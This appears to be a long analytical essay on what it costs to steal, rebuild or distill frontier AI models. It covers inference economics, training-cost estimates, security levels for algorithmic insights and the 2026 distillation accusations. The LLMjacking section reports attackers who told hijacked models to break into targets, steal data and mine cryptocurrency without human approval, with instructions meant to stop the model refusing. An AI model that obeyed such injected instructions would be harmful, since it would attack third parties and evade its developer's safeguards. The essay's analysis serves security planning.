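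The same sharing means that total parameters matter much less to a large operator than to a small one. A model with ten times as many total parameters as Large 4, but the same number active and the same cache, would have a 4-bit file of 6.1 TB. That would put it out of reach of someone with a few desktop machines. Running it would take at least six servers, raising the minimum rent from $24 to $144 an hour. An operator with 10,000 agents could link servers in groups of twelve, with each group running one copy shared by about 590 agents. The fleet would then need about 200 servers, fewer than the 250 in the basic estimate for Large 4. The connections between the servers would have to be very fast, but data centers already have such networks.

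Running costs also depend on how much a model writes to finish a task, which its size does not determine. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion, and they score within a point of each other on Artificial Analysis's general index. The average task on that index cost $2.01 with GLM-5.3 and $0.13 with MiMo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Pricing differences may account for part of this gap, so it only roughly indicates what the two models cost to run.

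### Whether expensive inference makes theft less worthwhile

Developers can improve a model's answers without changing its weights by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this reduces the value of the weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he wrote that rapid growth in inference during use would "lower the importance" of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. He softened this to "somewhat lower" in an October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

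He considers a case in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference compute used for each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights saves a thief the cost of training but not the cost of inference. If training costs $100 million and a year of inference costs $50 million, theft saves two-thirds of the first year's total. If inference becomes a hundred times as expensive, it costs $5 billion a year, and theft saves about 2 percent.

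The thief still saves the same $100 million but can get less work from the stolen model on a given budget. The 250 servers in the example could do a hundredth as much, and restoring the original output would take 25,000 servers at about $5.3 billion a year. This would be a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to sell a stolen model's services to millions of customers.

It matters much less to someone who wants help with only a few harmful tasks, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose such a task requires the model to write 10 million tokens. At 800 tokens per second, the rented server would take about three and a half hours and cost $83. If the task required a hundred times as many tokens, it would take about two weeks and cost $8,300. A group that could steal a frontier model's weights could almost certainly afford that.

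Time might be a better barrier than money. The server reaches 800 tokens per second only by running 40 attempts or subtasks in parallel. If every step of the task depended on the one before, a single agent writing 20 tokens per second would need 19 months to write a billion tokens. Giving one agent the whole server would shorten this, but communication between chips limits the gain. How much extra inference helps with dangerous tasks therefore depends on how far the work can be split up and whether the user can tell good answers from bad ones. Ord expects it to help most where someone can check the solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming.

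More inference can also make more models dangerous. Ord cites research by Epoch AI suggesting that ten times the inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Someone could therefore reach a dangerous level of ability with an older or weaker model, including one that is free to download, by running more inference on each task.

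*Scaling inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more optimistic about the threat from non-state attackers. It argues that terrorist groups would struggle to find the money or the machines to get much output from a stolen model. This would hold if one attack needed millions of dollars of inference, but that would buy hundreds of billions of tokens at the prices above. The essay also points out that if developers rely on inference instead of larger models, the model files will be smaller and harder to protect with limits on outgoing data.

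Ord's argument is also weaker for states, because they already have chips or can rent them. A government that runs its own models could switch some of the same machines to a stolen one and benefit from better weights without spending more on inference. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In one 2025 case, four engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server had eight chips, that rental would have provided more chips than the 10,000-agent fleet would use, though they may have been less powerful.

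How much a state gained from stolen weights would still depend on how many chips it had. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so if both countries had the same model, the United States could run about 16 times as many agents. *Scaling inference* makes this point about theft by states, and it is a good reason to think that stolen weights alone would not equalize two countries' AI research or economic output. It is less reassuring about an operation such as a cyberattack, for which a few hundred capable agents might be enough.

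Ord's softened wording therefore seems right for large commercial uses. But if a security team mainly worries about a few catastrophic uses, or about a state with its own data centers, the growing importance of inference gives it little reason to relax its protection of the weights.

### Why criminals often steal access instead

A criminal can avoid both the file transfer and the hardware by using a copy that someone else is already running. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, which includes using stolen account keys and taking over model servers left open to the internet. The model's size doesn't protect against this, because the weights never move and the victim supplies the chips.

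In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec observed one such operation through a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's software sent the decoy a full set of working instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the model was to find new targets, break into them, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

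A full run would cost about $1,500 at Mistral's prices if the model read 20,000 tokens and wrote 500 at each step. By using a stranger's service, the attackers make the stranger pay for this. They also stay anonymous and avoid having a provider close their own accounts.

The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for model services, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed configuration files, so the total measures interest, not successful attacks. The decoy did not carry out the attackers' instructions, so it is unclear how well their agent would have worked against real targets.

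Stolen access has drawbacks for the criminal. The owner may notice the bill or the slower service and cut off the access. A commercial model also keeps its developer's safeguards, which is why the attackers included instructions meant to keep it from refusing. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals and keep using the model indefinitely. For routine crime, though, a few days of free access may be enough, and the thief can move to another victim when it ends.

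## Pricing a rebuild by training from scratch

An organisation that rebuilds a model from scratch has to pay for the computing that a thief avoids, and for the experiments, staff and data needed to develop the model. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, an outsider can estimate the computing cost of the final training run to within a factor of about two. The other costs are usually larger and much harder to estimate.

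### From parameters to dollars

The estimate starts from the rule that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N counts only the active parameters and D the training tokens. Dividing the total by a chip's real working speed gives chip-hours, and the price of an hour turns those into dollars:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{6 \times N \times D}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \qquad \text{cost} = \text{chip-hours} \times \text{price per hour}$$

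Utilization is the share of the chip's advertised top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for ordinary training on Nvidia H800 chips and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good test of the method because DeepSeek (2024) published both the inputs and the bill. The model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

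$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The middle values of their ranges, 23 percent utilization and $2.12 per chip-hour, give 2.6 million chip-hours and a cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the ends of the ranges give $2.6 million and $12 million.

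*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million hours and $2.9 million. Its estimate of the hours was about 10 percent too low, but its cost estimate was only half of what DeepSeek reported, mostly because the calculation assumed cheaper chips. The hourly price is the least certain input here.

The rule also ignores the work of the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. This hardly matters for V3, because DeepSeek trained it mostly on short passages and spent only 4 percent of the training hours adapting it to longer ones. The omission can be much larger with long texts. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro with a million tokens in context needs only 27 percent of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 did, although it uses more parameters. Most of V3.2's work at that length must therefore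 have been attention. For a model trained heavily on very long texts, 6 × N × D gives only the minimum amount of arithmetic.

When the amount of training text is unknown, it is the largest source of uncertainty in the cost estimate. The worked examples assume 10 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 4, which would cost about $5 million at V3's cost per operation. If Mistral used 33 trillion tokens, the amount used to train V4-Pro, the cost would be $16.5 million.

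### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that its figure for V3 covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from R1, a separate DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek did not list R1's training among the costs. The figure nevertheless became famous as the price of catching up with the leading American models, and 80,000 Hours recounts that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

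The quoted figure also assumes that the chips are rented. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months. At the $400,000 per eight-chip server assumed earlier, buying that many would cost $102 million, about 18 times the quoted figure. Rent is a fair measure of one model's share of the hardware cost, because an owner can reuse the chips for the next model. But an organisation that cannot rent 2,048 good chips in one place has to raise the purchase price before it can start training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites outside estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

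Failed runs would add to the cost. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back and repeat any part of V3's training, but a less experienced team could not count on that.

Training text is another expense, and DeepSeek gives no price for it. At four bytes per token, 14.8 trillion tokens take up about 59 TB, or about 176 times the size of V3's weights at 4 bits. The Chinese engineers who trained a model in Malaysia carried their data there in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. A rebuild can therefore involve moving far more data than stealing the weights does, but no defender is trying to block the transfer.

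Reinforcement learning made up very little of V3's training cost. Everything after the initial training on text and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000 on reinforcement learning alone for its reasoning model M1, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). An estimate based on V3's proportions would leave out nearly all of M1's reinforcement learning cost.

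### Full development costs in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. They took the spending figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings, and the figure for OpenAI from an earlier estimate by their institute, Epoch AI.

| Company and period | Research and development computing | Share in final runs | Total per dollar of final runs |
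|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, which could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the company's share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that it owns. Still, all three companies, which differ greatly in size, spent several times more on other research computing than on final runs.

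Staff come on top. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the development cost of several leading models of its time and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent, including their shares in the company. If computing makes up the remaining 51 to 71 percent, staff raise the total by between 40 percent and 100 percent. Applying both adjustments to DeepSeek's models gives a rough price for developing each one:

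| Cost | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, computing only | $5.6 million | $16.5 million |
| All research computing (4 to 10 times as much) | $22–56 million | $66–165 million |
| With staff | $32–110 million | $93–320 million |

The V4-Pro column uses V3's cost of about $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP and covers only the initial training on text. This understates the cost of the final run, because DeepSeek also trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained V4-Pro to imitate them all. But a company spreads its research spending over several models, so counting all of it toward one model overstates the price. MiniMax's and Z.ai's yearly budgets are of the same order of magnitude as the estimate. A capable company that wanted to match V4-Pro without using its weights would probably have to spend $100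 million to $300 million.

Matching the best closed models costs far more. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least an estimated $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, though that also covers serving customers.

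These are the costs of running a whole company, so one model's share has to be inferred. If final runs took 10 to 20 percent of Anthropic's $5.93 billion, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in six months, across all the models it was training. That fits the chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which is based on Epoch's database. It shows the most expensive single run up to July 2026 costing hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. A newcomer aiming for the frontier would need hundreds of millions for the final run and probably several billion dollars for the work leading up to it.

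### Why a larger model can be a richer target

Someone who steals a model saves the cost of rebuilding it. How fast that saving grows with the model's size depends on how much text developers use to train larger models.

Researchers describe the trade-off with a formula for the model's prediction error, L:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error no model could avoid. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third as it is trained on more tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles N has to halve D, so the best choice balances the two terms. If α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, which is the same for small and large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85 × A, which gives a ratio of about 20.

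That ratio comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then tested their prediction on a new model, Chinchilla. Chinchilla used as much training compute as the older Gopher, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

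Training a conventional model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² FLOP, and its file at 16 bits takes up 2 × N bytes. Doubling the number of parameters therefore doubles the transfer time and quadruples the training cost a thief saves. The next table is based on usable outflow of 10 GB a day, a 1 percent chance of detection each day and V3's cost per operation. The last column is the saving multiplied by the chance of finishing the transfer undetected.

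| Parameters | File at 16 bits | Days to transfer | Training cost saved | Chance of success | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 14 | $1 million | 87% | $0.9 million |
| 140 billion | 280 GB | 28 | $4 million | 75% | $3 million |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 200 | $204 million | 13% | $27 million |
| 2 trillion | 4 TB | 400 | $815 million | 2% | $15 million |

A thief's expected saving peaks when the transfer takes about 2/p days, where p is the daily chance of detection. At p = 1 percent, the peak is at 200 days, which corresponds here to a model of a trillion parameters. Below that size, larger models are more attractive to steal, even though they take longer to transfer. At p = 0.1 percent, the peak moves to 2,000 days and ten trillion parameters. The calculation leaves out what happens to a thief who gets caught and the later cost of running the model.

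### Models that break the square rule

Current models rarely follow the 2022 recipe. Dividing the training compute by the file size gives a more general formula:

$$\text{FLOP saved per byte} = \frac{48}{\text{bits per parameter}} \times \frac{\text{active parameters}}{\text{total parameters}} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The formula no longer includes model size, so size matters only if the developer trains a larger model on more text, as the Chinchilla recipe requires. The table applies the formula to six models at 4 bits. It again uses V3's cost per operation and counts only the initial training on text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the token ratios for Chinchilla and for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives the figures for Apertus-70B, a conventional model.

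| Model | Training tokens per active parameter | File at 4 bits | Training cost saved | Saved per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 | 35 GB | $1.0 million | $29,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 4 GB | $1.2 million | $310,000 |
| Apertus-70B | 214 | 35 GB | $10.7 million | $310,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 336 GB | $5.6 million | $17,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2,460 | 142 GB | $4.2 million | $30,000 |
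| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 673 | 800 GB | $16.5 million | $21,000 |

Stealing a mixture-of-experts model saves less training compute per byte than stealing a dense model, because only some of its experts run on each token. Apertus-70B, a dense model, took about 6 million chip-hours to train, more than twice as many as the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, yet its file is about a tenth of the size. Larger mixture-of-experts models don't always save more compute per byte than smaller ones either. V4-Pro's file is 5.6 times as large as V4-Flash's, but it took only 3.9 times as much compute to train, because both were trained on about the same amount of text.

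**Small models trained on a great deal of text** take a lot of compute to train for their file size. Developers train them far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. Llama 3 8B took slightly more training compute than Chinchilla, but its file is about a ninth of the size. An outflow limit of 10 GB a day would delay the theft of a large model by months, but a 4 GB copy of a small one would get out in under ten hours.

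The saving per gigabyte is useful for ranking targets only if the thief is limited in how much data they can move. A thief would have little reason to mount a difficult operation to save $1.2 million in training costs, especially for a model that Meta releases for free. Someone who wants the strongest model will accept a lower saving per gigabyte to get it.

Spending on reinforcement learning makes the model file more valuable without making it larger. If DeepSeek spent as much on reinforcement learning for V4-Pro as on its initial training, a thief would save $33 million instead of $16.5 million by taking the same 800 GB. Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than ordinary training, because the model spends much of the time writing its attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than reading text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization in one part of their analysis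 and 1 to 10 percent in another. At those rates, the same number of operations would cost roughly two to seven times as much as in ordinary training.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss may be an example. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists it as having 120 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, and taking 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours to train. At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million. The model takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the cost is $70,000 per GB, four times as much as for DeepSeek-V3. At 30 percent utilization, the chips could have trained the model on 75 trillion tokens of text in that time. Unless OpenAI used that much text, a large part of the time probably went to reinforcement learning, or utilization was well below 30 percent.

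A security team that knows how much its company has spent on a model should use that figure rather than an estimate based on parameter count, because the cost of replacing the model can double in a year while its parameter count stays the same.

### Know-how that fits into a conversation

A newcomer who can afford enough chips must also know how to use them. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include model architectures, reinforcement learning methods, and techniques for cleaning training data and running finished models efficiently.

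With the help of 20 experts, they adapted RAND's earlier work on weights and found 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of those involve watching, listening or talking, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out an employee in conversation or approaching a former employee. The experts were most concerned about such human methods. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit several of the listed weaknesses, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

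Insights have no natural "size defense". The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is simple enough that an eavesdropper could have learned it from a phone call. Other insights are bulkier, and a complete training system can have tens of thousands of lines of code. But 50,000 lines at 40 bytes each take up only 2 MB. Transferring that much under a cap of 10 GB a day would take 17 seconds, compared with 52 days for the 4-bit file of Large 4.

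Developers therefore need other protections. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which use the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
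| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual staff behavior |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, shielded rooms |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No remote work on insights, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |

The main idea is to divide knowledge so that no single person or computer holds all of it. This is harder than protecting weights, because researchers have to know a method to improve it, and they often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels, but disagreed about whether the protection at higher levels would justify the damage to productivity and company culture.

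The value of stolen know-how also depends on who steals it. Weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable machines, but a training method is useless to someone who lacks the chips, data or engineers to apply it, unless they can sell it. A well-equipped rival could use the method to save money on every new model. A method that halved the cost of training would save $8 million on one run the size of V4-Pro's. A company that spent $500 million a year on final runs, as Epoch estimates OpenAI did in 2024, would save $250 million a year until competitors found the method themselves or something better replaced it.

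### What followers don't have to pay for

Much of this know-how becomes public without any theft. Denain and Wu reason that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a company that already knows the answer could build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost. It can learn from papers and rumours, study how a rival's model behaves or train on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible saves work. A follower that needed none of OpenAI's 2024 experiments could in principle have avoided 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research.

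No real follower gets that much for free. If copying were so effective, companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax seems to, at 22.6 percent, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Followers still have to test whether a published method works with their own data and chips, and papers often leave out details that took months to get right.

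DeepSeek itself borrowed two published methods for V4. One was Muon, a training algorithm that other researchers described in 2024, and the other was hyper-connections, a way of widening the paths between a model's layers. Hyper-connections often made training unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so its researchers developed a mathematical constraint that kept the signals under control. They also published the constraint, which lets other companies start from the corrected version.

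Better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Training V4-Flash on text took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than training V3 did. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model scores higher on most measures than the base model of V3.2, V3's successor. Part of the gain comes from using a smaller network and more than twice as much text, an approach that any later developer with enough data can copy.

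Followers who want only a particular skill can also avoid most of the training by starting from someone else's open weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama adapted to Southeast Asian languages. The adaptation involved training on another 200 billion tokens and then on several million examples of instructions and answers. It took about 76,000 chip-hours, or about $150,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus-70B, a model of the same size trained from random weights, took nearly 80 times as many chip-hours.

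## Pricing a rebuild from a model's outputs

A company that starts from someone else's free weights still needs good examples to train on, and it can get them by collecting a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The answers are cheap. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic had reported by June 2026 would have cost about $600,000 at ordinary prices, a tenth of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. But the company acquires only some of the stronger model's abilities, and it needs a capable model of its own to make much use of the answers.

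### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer prepares prompts that cover the skill the student should learn, such as repairing software, sends them to the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. For programming, software can do this filtering by running the teacher's code and checking the result.

The developer next trains the student on the answers that remain. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

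$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss falls as the student gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a 25 percent probability adds 1.39 to the loss, and one it gave 50 percent adds 0.69.

Companies that distill their own models have an advantage because they can see the probability the teacher model gave to every possible token. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60 percent and another 35 percent, the student model can learn both numbers from one example. An outsider usually sees only the finished text, so its student needs more examples to learn as much.

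Many developers continue with reinforcement learning, where a teacher can also help. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that imitators have used Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, and that DeepSeek had it grade answers against a scoring guide. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so the volume of text an imitator collects is a poor measure of how much its model learned. Reinforcement learning can also make a student better than its teacher, which is hard to do by copying answers alone.

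A project can be very small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and produced 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

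### Recovering actual weights through an online service

Distillation gives the student new weights that behave somewhat like the teacher's, but researchers have also recovered some of a model's real weights through an online service. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the output layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The method relied on data about token probabilities that the services gave to users, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the researchers warned them.

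The output layer is a tiny part of a large model. In Mistral Large 4, the embeddings and output layer together have about 3 billion of the 1,050 billion parameters. Someone who recovered both in full would have 0.3 percent of the weights and could not run the model. The inner layers are much harder to reconstruct because many later layers transform their results before the user sees them. The public accusations of 2026 all concern answers and written reasoning, not recovered weights.

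### When distillation breaks the rules

Distillation is legal in itself, and American and Chinese companies both use it. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese company that trains a rival model on Claude's answers therefore breaks a contract, and usually has to misrepresent who it is to get them.

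As of June 2026, US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

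### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek earlier that month, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In June, Anthropic told two senators about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, Euronext reports. That campaign targeted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning skills, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

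| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | June |

The operators in the June case used almost 25,000 accounts, each averaging about 26 exchanges a day. A busy person might have that many, so a provider has to look for patterns across many accounts.

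Anthropic based the February accusations on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published the records. The company also has an interest in the outcome and argued for chip export controls in the same announcement. But its claims are specific enough that the accused companies could answer them in detail.

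The US government made broader claims. The White House accused China in April, as Euronext notes. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot AI had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models and had used Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

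The agencies list the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly used, but don't say how much the companies took from each or how the agencies know. Some of the dates also don't fit. The DeepSeek list covers "late 2024" to "mid-2025" and concerns data for training V3 and R1, but it includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so the newer American models could have helped with later updates but not with the original versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

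Some evidence comes from outside the US government and the companies that complained. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had proposed outflow limits, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude. It does not show how much of K3's ability came from that text, or how Moonshot got it, since the web now contains a great deal of Claude's writing.

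Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). DeepSeek told the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although its base model was trained on web pages containing AI-written text. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

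China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. It called distillation a "neutral technical means" and accused Washington of double standards, because some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not address the charge that companies used thousands of fake accounts to get the answers.

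### What the answers cost

The price of a campaign is the number of answers, multiplied by their average length and the price per token. For the campaign attributed to Alibaba's affiliates, an average of 1,000 tokens and a price of $20 per million tokens give

$$28.8 \text{ million} \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1 \text{ million}} = \$576{,}000$$

At about a thousand tokens per answer and four bytes per token, the answers would take up about 115 GB. Both assumptions are guesses. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which is only loosely consistent with a thousand tokens each, and answers that include long reasoning would be much longer.

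| Average answer | Tokens collected | Cost at $20 per million | Size of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 29 billion | $576,000 | 115 GB |
| 5,000 tokens | 144 billion | $2.9 million | 576 GB |
| 20,000 tokens | 576 billion | $11.5 million | 2.3 TB |

Prompts cost extra. If the teacher is given ten prompt tokens for every token it generates, at $4 per million prompt tokens, the cost in the first row rises by $1.2 million to about $1.7 million. Buying subscriptions in bulk, as the agencies say the Chinese companies did, would lower it.

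In the first row, the text is about a fifth of the size of Large 4's 4-bit file. With the longest answers, it is bigger than the 16-bit file. But an outflow limit does not stop it, because the limit has to let answers through. Over the 45 days of the campaign, 115 GB comes to 2.6 GB a day, which would be less than a thousandth of the 3.5 TB of text a day estimated earlier for OpenAI's API.

The imitator also has to pay to train the student. The next table assumes a student the size of Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, and uses V3's cost per operation. The reinforcement learning figure is what MiniMax spent on that stage for its M1 model.

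| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 28.8 million answers of 1,000 tokens | $576,000 |
| Training the student on them three times over | $43,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | $530,000 |
| **Total if the student starts from free weights** | **$1.1 million** |
| Training the student's base model on 10 trillion tokens | $5 million |
| **Total if the company trains its own base model** | **$6.1 million** |

Neither total includes staff, failed experiments or other research computing. For a company that already pays for these, the answers are a minor expense. On the same assumptions, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $260,000, or 0.2 percent of what it spent on research computing in a year.

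The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out data obtained through distillation. Buying that data could not have added much. Even if DeepSeek had collected a billion tokens from each of the 12 models on the agencies' list, at $20 per million, it would have paid $240,000, adding about 4 percent to the figure. The objection is stronger if it refers to the cost of developing the teacher models. A company with no stronger model to learn from would need another way to produce equally good examples, which could cost far more than buying them.

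### Why the teacher's size hardly affects the price

A thousand-token answer takes up about 4 KB however large the teacher model is. An outflow limit that would delay the theft of a very large model's weights for years therefore gives no extra protection against distillation.

The teacher's size does somewhat affect the price per token. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million, 28.8 billion tokens from Large 4 would cost about $60,000. The same number of tokens would cost $1.7 million at the $60 per million that OpenAI once charged for GPT-4. A company that can afford to train a large model can afford any price in this range.

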